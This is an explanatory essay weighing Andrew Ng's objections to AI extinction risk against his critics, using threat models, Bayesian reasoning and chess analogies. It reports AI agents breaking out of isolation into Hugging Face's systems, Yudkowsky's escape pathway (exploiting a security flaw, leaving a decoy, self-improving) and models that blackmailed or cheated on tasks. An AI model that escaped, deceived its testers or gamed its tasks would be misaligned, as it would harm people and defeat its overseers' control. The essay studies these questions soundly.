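# Could AI cause human extinction without a stated mechanism, and must AI be fully controllable to be safe?

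## The two arguments and the terms they use

The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on May 30, 2023. Its signatories hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Meta's leaders did not sign. (Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, puts the statement in 2024 in a 2025 article, Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*; the press release settles the date.)

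The organisers deliberately kept the sentence short, and it contains no account of how AI would kill anyone. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that they wanted to open up discussion and that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, gave more detail to reporters who asked. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reported that he had emailed CBS a list of "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", including biological weapons, but a list of dangers does not describe a sequence of events that leads to human extinction.

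About a week after the statement appeared, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start the AI research team Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, responded in a letter to his newsletter's readers. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) accepted that AI carries risks of bias, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and concentrated power, but wrote that he did not understand how it could lead to extinction. He respected several of the signatories, so he promised to talk to people who thought it could and to report what he learned.

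In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in the Halloween issue of the newsletter The Batch, Andrew Ng wrote that the people he had sought out worried, for example, that a malicious person might use AI to make a biological weapon, or that an AI system might inadvertently drive humans to extinction, as humans have done to other species. He found their arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He repeated this finding in a lecture for an online course, where he also commented on control. In December, he told senators in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, "I don't see any plausible path for AI to lead to human extinction."

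The passage in the lecture is short, and two different arguments run together in it.

### The mechanism objection

Ng's complaint about vagueness, with its steps separated, goes as follows:

1. People who fear extinction by AI, when Ng asks them how it would happen, give no specific account.
2. What they do say amounts to "it could happen", sometimes with the addition that AI is a new kind of technology and so might turn out differently. Every new technology was once a new kind of technology.
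3. Nobody can prove a negative, so sceptics do not owe anyone a proof that AI will never cause extinction.
4. Therefore the fear gives no reason to act.

Ng's report of vague answers is a factual claim about conversations he had in 2023 with people he does not name. A better answer would overturn it, so the claim can go out of date.

Ng is surely right that no one can prove a negative, at least about predictions of this kind. He says in both the newsletter and the Senate statement that he can no more prove AI harmless than he can prove that radio waves from Earth will not lead space aliens to find us and wipe us out. The comparison illustrates well that a bare possibility deserves very little attention. It is less effective at showing that AI belongs in the same class as the aliens, because people are spending money to build AI.

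To get from "nobody has told me how" to "there is no reason to act", Ng also needs the unstated premise that if AI were at all likely to kill everyone, somebody could describe how by now. This is plausible for some dangers, since an engineer who fears that a bridge will fall can usually point to the weak part. It is much less plausible for other dangers, and much of the dispute depends on which kind AI is.

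Ng's position in the Senate statement is milder than the lecture alone would suggest. He asks Congress to fund government agencies to write realistic scenarios of AI catastrophe, set out the steps in each and estimate their likelihood, and he works through an example himself. He opposes regulation of the technology itself, such as licences for large AI models. So he applies his objection to costly precautions, not to research.

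### The partial-control argument

The remarks about control answer a different worry, which is that people are building something they cannot fully govern:

1. People have long controlled things far more powerful than any single person, such as corporations and nation states.
2. People do not fully control aircraft. Wind and turbulence push them about, and pilots make mistakes.
3. Aircraft are valuable and safe all the same. Many people died in the early ones, and engineers and regulators learned from the accidents, built better machines and wrote better rules.
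4. AI developers are likewise learning to control AI better, and it is becoming safer.
5. Therefore the lack of full control does not make AI unsafe.

Ng uses corporations and states to show that greater power does not make something uncontrollable, and aircraft to show that something can be safe without being fully controlled. Because the examples support separate claims, an objection to one would not refute the other.

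On a modest reading, the conclusion is that incomplete control does not by itself show that AI is unsafe. The argument establishes this easily, because aircraft are a counterexample to the claim that a thing is safe only when people control it completely. On a more ambitious reading, the conclusion is that AI is safe, or will become safe by the same route as aircraft. That requires AI to resemble aircraft in whatever made them safe. Ng's own account shows that one such feature was that each early crash left plenty of people alive to examine the wreck.

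Three terms help distinguish the readings. *Full control* is the ability to determine everything a system does. *Sufficient control* is the ability to keep a system within safe limits, whatever else it does. A *recoverable failure* is one after which people can still repair the damage and change the system. Pilots and engineers have sufficient control of aircraft without full control. They acquired it through failures that killed people on board but were recoverable for everyone else.

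Ng's opponents were already challenging this point in 2023. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, told the same session of the Senate forum that coming general AI systems are different and that "we can't just use the same playbook" as in the past fifty years (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). His written statement argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI, and if so, the history of aviation is the wrong precedent.

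### Why one argument can fail without the other

If someone published a detailed account of how AI could cause human extinction, and every expert who examined it found the steps credible, that would answer the mechanism objection. It would not necessarily refute the partial-control argument, because the account might depend on failures that developers can prevent by keeping their systems within safe limits. Similarly, a credible account of how a wing could break off an aeroplane is not a reason to avoid flying.

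Suppose instead that AI turns out to be quite unlike aircraft, and that people cannot keep very capable systems within useful limits. The partial-control argument then fails, at least on its ambitious reading. The mechanism objection might survive, because a system that people cannot restrain will not necessarily kill them all, and a sceptic may still ask how it would. The mechanism objection concerns what evidence a fear needs, and the partial-control argument concerns how much control safety requires, so showing that Ng is wrong about one does not show that he is wrong about the other.

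Ng also questions the motives of people who warn about AI, which is separate from both arguments. He told the Senate that large companies hype fear to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new competitors, that non-profits raise money to fight phantoms they created, and that individuals gain visibility and speaking fees. Some of this may well be true. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Hinton, at a conference in August 2026, acknowledged that fear-mongering and financial interest play a part, but still thought there was "a lot to worry about". A speaker's interest is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't settle whether they are true.

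### Agents, alignment, extinction and risk

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages. Unlike a simple chatbot, which only replies, an agent can do damage without a person carrying out its suggestions.

*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and *misalignment* is the lack of that match. In his Senate statement, Ng gives the example of an AI system that is asked to reduce carbon emissions and decides that the best way is to wipe out humans. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or stop a system's actions. Misalignment can occur without loss of control, as when a developer notices that a system is pursuing the wrong thing and switches it off. The bioweapon scenario that some of Ng's interviewees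 feared might involve neither, since the AI system could be doing exactly what its user asked.

These notions also appear in legislation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, points out that a recital of the European Union's AI Act lists unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves, among the systemic risks of AI. The same recital covers weapons, cyberattacks and major accidents. The list shows that lawmakers took these dangers seriously enough to name them, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

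*Human extinction* means the death of every human being. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, as Vermeer notes in Scientific American, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects while people survive, for example under a lasting tyranny. Describing how AI could bring down governments therefore doesn't answer the mechanism objection, which is about extinction. Even if a sceptic shows that some people would always survive, their situation could still be intolerable.

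A *hazard* is anything that can cause harm, while a *risk* combines the probability of the harm with its size. Ng mentions in the lecture that another asteroid might strike the planet and wipe us out. The harm would be as large as possible, but the risk over the coming century is small because such a strike is so improbable. Saying "it could happen" only identifies a hazard. Going further requires a *threat model*, an account of what could cause the harm, by which steps, with which capabilities and past which barriers. A *pathway* is one ordered chain of events within a threat model, from a first failure to a stated end such as extinction. An *acceptable risk* is a probability and size of harm that a stated standard allows, and "safe" means at or below that standard. Safety in this sense never requires a probability of zero, which is one reason Ng's refusal to prove a negative is fair.

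### The dispute in late 2026

For three years after Ng's lecture, the dispute was mostly among specialists. It became public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post received 150 million views, according to Constantin. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger also said that the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

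Researchers use the term p(doom) for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe of this order. Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Hinton has said 10 to 20 per cent for extinction, without so short a deadline, and Elon Musk has given figures as high as 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, is near the top of the range at 99.99 per cent. Ng is at the bottom, with an illustrative estimate for the Senate of about one in ten million over a century. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that any number is a wild guess but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

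These people are not all estimating the same thing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The numbers also don't come from measurement. Hinton, whose own figure is among those newspapers repeat most, told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess". The spread of estimates is best read as a record of how far informed people disagree, and it doesn't provide the account that Ng asked for.

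Other sceptics have been as firm as Ng. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Coxon's television appearance in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He grants that AI is already causing harm and carries many real risks, but complains that attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings "made up".

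Ng's view has hardened. In September he told Bloomberg TV that fears of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reported that remark along with his acknowledgement that AI brings risks, including in cybersecurity. On October 22, at a conference in New Delhi, he called the claim that a company's technology could wipe out humanity "ridiculous", "because technology just doesn't work that way". In 2023 he had said that he could not see how extinction would happen and that nobody had told him. His newer statement that technology doesn't work that way is a positive claim about technology, and other people's vague answers cannot support it.

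Ng has kept the partial-control argument nearly intact. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports that he told the New Delhi audience that "we can't control airplanes perfectly", but that engineers have made them safer by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. He has also applied the argument to a recent case. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) recounts that in July OpenAI was testing AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Ng called what happened "engineering problems to be solved" and, referring to the long process that had made flying safe, said "We are now in the middle of that process with AI."

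## What counts as a concrete threat model

Ng complained that nobody could tell him specifically how AI would cause extinction. Whether that is still true depends on how much a specific account must contain. Computer security engineers and safety engineers routinely write accounts of how harm could happen, and they have fairly settled conventions for what to include.

In computer security, a threat model has five parts: the *asset* that needs protecting, the *adversary* who might attack it, the adversary's *capability*, the *steps* the adversary would take, in order, and the *defences* against them. A hospital might name its patient records as the asset and a criminal gang as the adversary. The gang can send convincing emails but cannot enter the building. It would trick a clerk into giving up a password, log in, copy the records and demand a ransom. The hospital's defences are a second login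 code and staff who notice large downloads. Anyone can dispute any part of this model. For example, if the gang could bribe a cleaner, the hospital has misjudged the gang's capability and needs another defence.

Safety engineers mostly deal with accidents, not attacks. They start from a hazard, such as a tank of chlorine, and an event they want to prevent, such as a leak that reaches a town. A *fault tree* works backwards from that event to the failures that could produce it, joining them with AND where all must occur and OR where any one is enough. A *barrier* is anything that has to fail before the hazard does harm. Suppose chlorine reaches the town only if a valve sticks and an alarm also fails. If each fails one time in a hundred, independently of the other, both fail together one time in ten thousand. If a single power cut disables both, the probability could be far higher.

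AI could be dangerous by malfunctioning, like a stuck valve, or by looking for ways past safeguards, like a thief who finds one door locked and tries the next. A misaligned system that could deceive its developers would be both a hazard they had built and, in effect, an adversary. A threat model for it would have to cover both the failures that produced the system and the barriers it would try to get around.

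### An asteroid as the model case

For an asteroid impact, scientists can fill in nearly every part. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid roughly ten kilometres across hit what is now Mexico, and about three quarters of all species died out. Its destructive capability can be calculated. At a density of 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a speed of 20 kilometres per second, it would have carried about 3 × 10²³ joules, or about 75 million megatons of TNT. Such an impact throws dust, soot and sulphur high into the atmosphere, which dims the sunlight, so plants stop growing and animals starve. The barriers are telescopes that find the asteroid in time and spacecraft that push it off course, which NASA tested successfully on a small asteroid in 2022.

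Even in this case the last step is the least certain. Nobody knows whether such an impact would kill everyone, because some people might survive for years on stored food. Anyone who takes a danger seriously only when every step is certain would have to dismiss asteroids too.

### A scale of specificity

Accounts of a danger can be specific to very different degrees. The table sets out five levels, with an asteroid and AI as examples.

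| Level | Asteroid | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility | Something from space might kill everyone. | AI might kill everyone. |
| Type of cause | An asteroid might hit the Earth. | Someone might use AI to make a biological weapon. |
| Pathway with its barriers | Telescopes miss a large asteroid, or a deflection mission fails; the impact darkens the sky and harvests end. | A misaligned system deceives its testers, copies itself to outside computers, acquires a weapon and overcomes attempts to stop it. |
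| Scenario with actors and dates | Astronomers spot the object in March 2031, six months before impact, and governments launch too late. | A particular company trains the system in one year and loses control of it in the next, while a particular government hesitates. |
| Pathway with a probability for each step | A figure for the chance that the object exists, that telescopes miss it, that deflection fails and that nobody survives. | A figure for the chance of deception, of escape, of acquiring the weapon and of defeating every defence. |

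The order is loose, since a vivid scenario with dates can omit a barrier that a plain pathway would have to name. A more specific account usually describes a less probable danger, because each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. People tend to overlook this. In his Senate statement, Ng quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that people who are asked about the chance of a tsunami in California will picture tsunamis and so overestimate it. Ng was warning about fears of AI, but the remark applies equally to the concrete scenarios he asks for, because a well-told scenario can frighten readers more than the evidence justifies.

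### What the critics ask for

Ng says the people he interviewed gave him bare possibilities and types of cause. He wants the most specific level of threat model, a series of steps whose probabilities he can multiply together.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain that AI safety researchers describe loss of control in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", that is, by reasoning from general principles. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that intelligence does not imply benevolence and Nick Bostrom's that a superintelligence could outwit any containment. They find a 2023 catalogue of AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues fairly detailed about human misuse, but say that for genuine loss of control it offers only the conjecture that a superintelligence would deceive people. They also say that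 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn of misaligned goals without explaining how an AI agent would turn them into large-scale damage. Dubber and Lazar conclude that such work shows catastrophe is conceivable but gives little guidance on what to do.

Unlike Ng, they do not dismiss the danger. They think vague accounts encourage people to wait for clearer signs, so they supply a pathway of their own, in which a state builds an autonomous AI agent for cyberattacks on electricity, fuel and water supplies and then loses control of it. To show that this is feasible, they cite existing AI tools for each of the seven stages in a standard list of the stages of a cyberattack. They concede that their case is weakest for the final stage, in which the agent decides for itself how to carry out its mission. Their pathway is much more specific than the work they criticise, but it leads to a "catastrophic risk"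 in the sense of the legal scholar Richard Posner, which need not mean extinction. His scale runs from the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 up to large asteroid strikes. A society without electricity for months would belong on that scale, even though most of its members might still be alive.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and asked what each one took for granted. They found that almost none discussed the material and social conditions that any future AI would depend on, such as chips, server farms, investment and politics. The papers treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply grow. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil want these conditions considered, and the scale leaves them out. Their demand is fair. In a threat model, these conditions are part of capability, because a system that needs a power station and a chip factory has weak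 points that a disembodied mind does not.

Adding probabilities would not satisfy Bareis and colleagues. They found such calculations to be very common in the papers and regard them as part of the problem, because numbers give speculation an "aura of perceived objectivity". An author who did what Ng asked would therefore be doing what these critics object to. Their review covers only two academic databases, searched in September 2024, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. A detailed pathway posted online or published in 2025 would not be in their sample.

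Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, asks a different kind of question, about what would count as a test. In June 2023 he published a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words telling people to stop "freaking out" about AI, according to Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. He made his case at length on Lex Fridman's podcast, and Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break it into premises, so the wording is theirs rather than his:

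1. Arguments for existential risk from AI contain no testable hypothesis and no predictive model, and nothing could falsify them.
2. Claims of that sort are religious speculation and not science.
3. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.
4. The arguments also contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI system clever enough to destroy the world and yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it.
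5. Therefore the arguments are unfounded speculation.

Koçak and colleagues compare this with Yudkowsky's reasoning on the same podcast, which is more specific than Andreessen's description suggests. In Yudkowsky's account, developers train AI systems on computers connected to the internet. A system that understood its surroundings and could find security flaws would escape through one of them, because asking a person for help would be slow and might raise the alarm. It would leave a decoy behind, move to computers that nobody was watching and improve itself there until it was "smart enough to kill everyone". The early steps are definite enough to watch for, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can breach outside systems without permission. The last step describes an ability but not how the system would use it, so the pathway doesn't quite answer the question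 Ng asked.

The people Ng met may not have been unusually evasive. Across all the AI topics and speakers they analysed, including optimists, Koçak and colleagues found that about a third of causal premises were left unstated. These premises matter a great deal because, on existential risk, the two sides disagreed disproportionately about causes and forecasts, and much less than expected about present facts.

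### Vague, untestable, improbable

The critics make three complaints, often together. An account is *vague* if it leaves out parts of the threat model. It is *untestable* if no observation would count against it. It is *improbable* if the events it describes are unlikely to happen.

An account can be vague, untestable or improbable without having the other two faults. "Something in this river is making people ill" is vague, but a laboratory could test it tomorrow. A forecast that a certain machine will attack its owners in 2900, with no earlier sign, is precise, but nobody alive can test it. A prediction that a ten-kilometre asteroid will hit Earth this century is precise, and anyone with a good telescope can test it, but it is very improbable.

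Ng makes two of the complaints. In the lecture he objects that the accounts are vague. For the Senate, he wrote out a pathway himself, in which an AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, other AI systems fail to stop it, and it gets hold of the means, perhaps nuclear weapons. He judged the risk to be "vanishingly small". That is a reasonable thing to argue about, but it concerns the likelihood of a mechanism he had already described.

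Andreessen's argument is harder to untangle because it combines different objections. His third premise is an objection that the claim is improbable, since an extraordinary claim starts with a low probability. He also alleges a contradiction, which is a separate objection and not very convincing. A system can be extremely good at reaching goals and still have a goal that its makers never intended.

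His complaint about testing is stronger, though an extinction claim can be proved false but not confirmed. If someone predicts that AI will kill everyone by 2035, anyone alive in 2036 will know the prediction was wrong, but nobody could confirm it if it were right. The useful tests are therefore of the earlier steps, and Bareis and colleagues rightly object that the literature is unclear about which signs to look for. One paper in their sample, by Yudkowsky, suggests that clear evidence of human-level AI might appear only within two years of its arrival. That claim is testable, but perhaps too late for the result to be of much use.

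*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) contrasts observable risks, such as lost jobs, with speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence, and says that the observable ones meet the scientific criterion of falsifiability. It also claims to refute each link in the argument for extinction with evidence from 2023 to 2025. These two complaints are in tension, because any link that evidence can refute is falsifiable.

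### From "no mechanism" to "no reason to act"

If Ng is right that nobody has stated a mechanism, that is evidence against the danger only to the extent that someone would probably have stated one by now if the danger were real.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability that someone gives to the danger before asking for a mechanism. Let *q* be the share of real dangers of this kind that would still lack a stated mechanism, and *r* the same share for imaginary dangers. After learning that there is no mechanism, the person should revise the probability to

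*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*)

This example sets *p* at 10 per cent, purely for illustration, and *r* at 1, meaning nobody ever produces a mechanism for an imaginary danger. If half of real dangers would also lack one (*q* = 50 per cent), the probability falls from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent. If 90 per cent of them would, it falls only to about 9.1 per cent. Ng's objection is strong against dangers as easy to explain as a failing bridge, for which *q* might be 10 per cent and the probability would drop to about 1.1 per cent.

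Setting *r* at 1 assumes that imaginary dangers never come with a mechanism. This favours Ng, because people often invent mechanisms for imaginary dangers. If one in five came with a mechanism, the 5.3 per cent figure would rise to 6.5 per cent and the 9.1 per cent figure to 11.1 per cent. The 11.1 per cent figure is slightly higher than the estimate before anyone asked for a mechanism, because real dangers would then lack a mechanism more often than imaginary ones.

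The argument therefore depends on *q*, and people can reasonably disagree about it. It would be high if a very capable system would use methods that nobody has thought of. A danger can be real while its mechanism is unknown. In the 1950s epidemiologists showed that smoking causes lung cancer, long before biologists could trace how smoke damages a cell. But the epidemiologists had thousands of deaths to count, and there are no past extinctions by AI to count, so a sceptic has more reason to ask for a mechanism than a smoker had in 1955.

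The same formula applies to missing observations. El Louadi argues that sixty years without any sign of self-improving machines or lethal misalignment "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism". He is right about the direction of the update, but its size depends on how likely a real danger was to show itself by November 2025, when he wrote, and he does not estimate that. If machines can begin to improve themselves only once they are about as good at research as people are, most of those sixty years would have passed without any sign of it even if the danger were real. He replies that AI performance has risen smoothly with computing power, with no sudden break. This is a good argument against predictions of a sudden jump, but a weaker one against predictions of gradual loss of control. He also listed "autonomous strategic awareness" among the things nobody had observed. The Hugging Face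 break-in happened less than eight months after he wrote. It is debatable whether it showed such awareness, but there is now more evidence than he described.

None of these calculations shows that there is no reason to act. A probability of 5.3 per cent is one chance in nineteen that everyone dies. Someone would have to believe that fewer than one real danger in a million lacks a stated mechanism to get from 10 per cent down to Ng's illustrative one in ten million because of the missing mechanism alone. But Ng never started at 10 per cent. Someone who starts at one in ten million ends at one in twenty million when *q* is a half, and that result is low almost entirely because the starting figure was low. The starting figure needs a separate justification, which people's failure to describe a mechanism cannot provide.

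Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) gave extinction a lower priority on other grounds in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the Statement on AI Risk appeared. They accepted that recent progress had perhaps raised the probability that a future AI system would wipe out humanity, but denied that this was a global priority, arguing that harm from people misusing AI is more likely and will come sooner. Their argument doesn't depend on whether anyone has described a mechanism, so new scenarios alone would not answer it.

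### Who has to prove what

Ng says he cannot prove a negative, and nobody should ask him to, but that does not put the burden of proof entirely on the people who are worried. Where the burden falls depends on who is proposing to do something and on which mistake would be worse. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries it because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. The manufacturer of a new medicine also carries it, and a patient who fears side effects does not have to explain the chemistry first.

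A campaigner who wants governments to halt AI development would impose a very large burden, so it is fair to expect a detailed pathway to harm from him. Someone who wants a few laboratories to report dangerous behaviour needs to show much less. A company that wants to train a more powerful system is also making a proposal, and its neighbours may ask how it has checked that the system is safe. Lazar and colleagues, who are not alarmists, want society to follow the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious harm does not justify delaying protection against it.

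*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that the case against worrying about extinction appears widely in newspapers and opinion pieces, but that hardly any scholarly work develops it rigorously. If vagueness counts against people who worry about extinction, it should also count against their critics, at least when those critics claim that extinction cannot happen.

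The comparison with space aliens, which Ng uses to make his point about proof, fits poorly with the mechanism objection because the alien threat has a mechanism. Jared Diamond, a scientist quoted in an opinion piece in Daily Maverick (2024), warned that extraterrestrials might treat people as people have treated gorillas and unfamiliar humans, and "kill, infect, dissect, conquer, displace, or enslave us". They could locate the Earth from its radio signals and make the long journey here, a rough pathway that is arguably no vaguer than what Ng heard about AI. Sensible people still don't worry about it, because astronomers have searched for signals from other civilisations on and off since 1960 and have found none. They dismiss the alien threat as improbable, and to put AI in the same class Ng would have to show that extinction by AI is improbable too.

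## Why a detailed account of extinction by AI is hard to give

People who worry about extinction by AI give several reasons why a detailed account would be hard to write even if the danger were real. If these reasons hold up, Ng's objection is much weaker. But some reasons are better than others, and some could be used to defend a bad argument as easily as a good one.

### The chess argument

Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any person. To predict its moves, a player would have to be at least as good as it is, but even a beginner can predict that it will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, apply this to AI in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that as a system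 gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, while it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains what such a prediction requires. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot guess a single turn, yet he is confident of arriving because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way. He could not predict where the car would end up without knowing both his friend's goal and his friend's ability.

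The rules of chess determine the opponent's goal, but nobody knows what goals a future AI system will have. The argument for extinction depends on the system having a goal that human survival would obstruct, though not on knowing exactly what that goal is. The comparison with chess gives no reason to expect such a goal.

People know how good Stockfish is because it has a long record of games, all played under the same rules and almost all with equal forces. There is no such record of conflicts between humanity and AI systems. A real conflict would have no fixed rules, and people would start with nearly all the resources, including the armies, the power stations and the computers that the AI system runs on.

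In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how much extra material helps a weaker player against the chess engine Stockfish. With a rating of about 1100, a modest amateur level, titotal estimated the chance of winning an equal game at one in 1.3 million at best. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mainly by exchanging pieces until the extra queen decided the game. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal's first win came after about fifty games. The blogger concludes that enough resources can beat any amount of intelligence, and that a rogue AI discovered early would find it hard to "outthink a missile headed for your server farm".

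Newer evidence is less reassuring. Stockfish's developers built it for equal games, but volunteers at the open-source project Leela Chess Zero have trained programs to play with pieces missing. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which strong club players and masters started a rook ahead. The program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. It ran on a home computer, moved quickly and played up to a dozen opponents at once, while each opponent had 90 minutes plus extra time for every move. It kept positions so complicated that people eventually overlooked something.

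An older essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, estimated that losing a queen would reduce AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, from a rating of about 3500 to about 1500, so any grandmaster should beat it easily. According to Leela Chess Zero, a person who starts a queen ahead of its program in fast games now needs a rating of around 2400, close to international master level, just to break even. Some of the difference arises because fast games favour the machine. Even so, the advantage a person needs clearly depends on how well the program has learned to play from behind, which can't be inferred from its strength in equal games.

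The chess analogy doesn't show how large an advantage humanity would need against a more intelligent AI. As titotal concedes, the real world has secrets, new technology and opportunities for betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. Both chess players can also see the board, while people might not know that a conflict had begun. The chess argument is a good reply to the claim that an outcome must be unlikely because nobody can predict the steps, but it gives no independent reason to think that AI will ever be as far ahead of humanity as Stockfish is of a beginner.

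### A system that nobody has built

The AI system that people fear doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it, and anyone who describes what it would do must first assume how capable it is. Readers will reasonably doubt that a system with modest abilities could kill everyone, but they will call an account that assumes enormous abilities science fiction.

But then the conclusion can be no better than the assumption. Some definitions make this easy to miss. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition, a superintelligent system that wanted to kill everyone would succeed more or less by definition. This doesn't show that anyone could build such a system, or that a system brilliant at research would also be good at seizing power.

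According to a Lawfare review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open three questions that they perhaps cannot settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are harsher in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run an AI company and are answering critics who say their work will destroy the world. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they argue that a theory about how developers train AI should also predict something about the weaker systems that already exist, and that nobody can test a theory that predicts nothing until superintelligence arrives.

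Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems. They list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail by an Anthropic model and cheating on programming tasks, and say one would expect this if AI systems had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human. Both sides can claim the same behaviour as support, so neither has said clearly enough in advance what would count against its view.

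They also disagree about how much good behaviour should count. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on a chatbot's friendliness, since its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. The comparison is a bit unfair, because people have long experience of colleagues and very little of AI systems. But Barnett and colleagues are right that if friendly behaviour counts for nothing and unfriendly behaviour counts as confirmation, no behaviour could count against the theory.

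An account can therefore reasonably be sketchy about its final steps, because the AI system involved does not exist yet. But there is little excuse for leaving out the early steps, which involve systems much like those that exist now.

### What detail does to probability

Suppose a writer describes ten steps to extinction, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The whole account is unlikely even though each step is likely, and adding any further step that is not certain would make it less likely.

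The probability of each stage should be estimated as if the earlier stages had already happened. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that the election forecaster Nate Silver probably judged Donald Trump's chances in the later primaries without imagining how the world would look if Trump had already won the early ones.

Suppose there are twenty independent routes to extinction, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. A sceptic could correctly judge each route very unlikely and still be wrong to dismiss the danger as a whole.

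Soares reasons this way in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022). He says that most possible outcomes of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, are ruinous, and that humanity survives in only a narrow range of them. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 per cent. If he is right, ruin could come by many routes, so it can be likely even if he can't say which route it will take.

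The best reply is that the routes are probably not independent. Most of them depend on the same condition, such as someone building a very capable misaligned system. If that has a probability of 1 per cent, and each of the twenty routes would then have a 50 per cent chance, each route still has an overall probability of 0.5 per cent. But the total is now only about 1 per cent, because it can't exceed the probability of the shared condition, however many routes are added. Anyone who argues that AI could kill everyone in many ways therefore still has to defend the condition those ways share.

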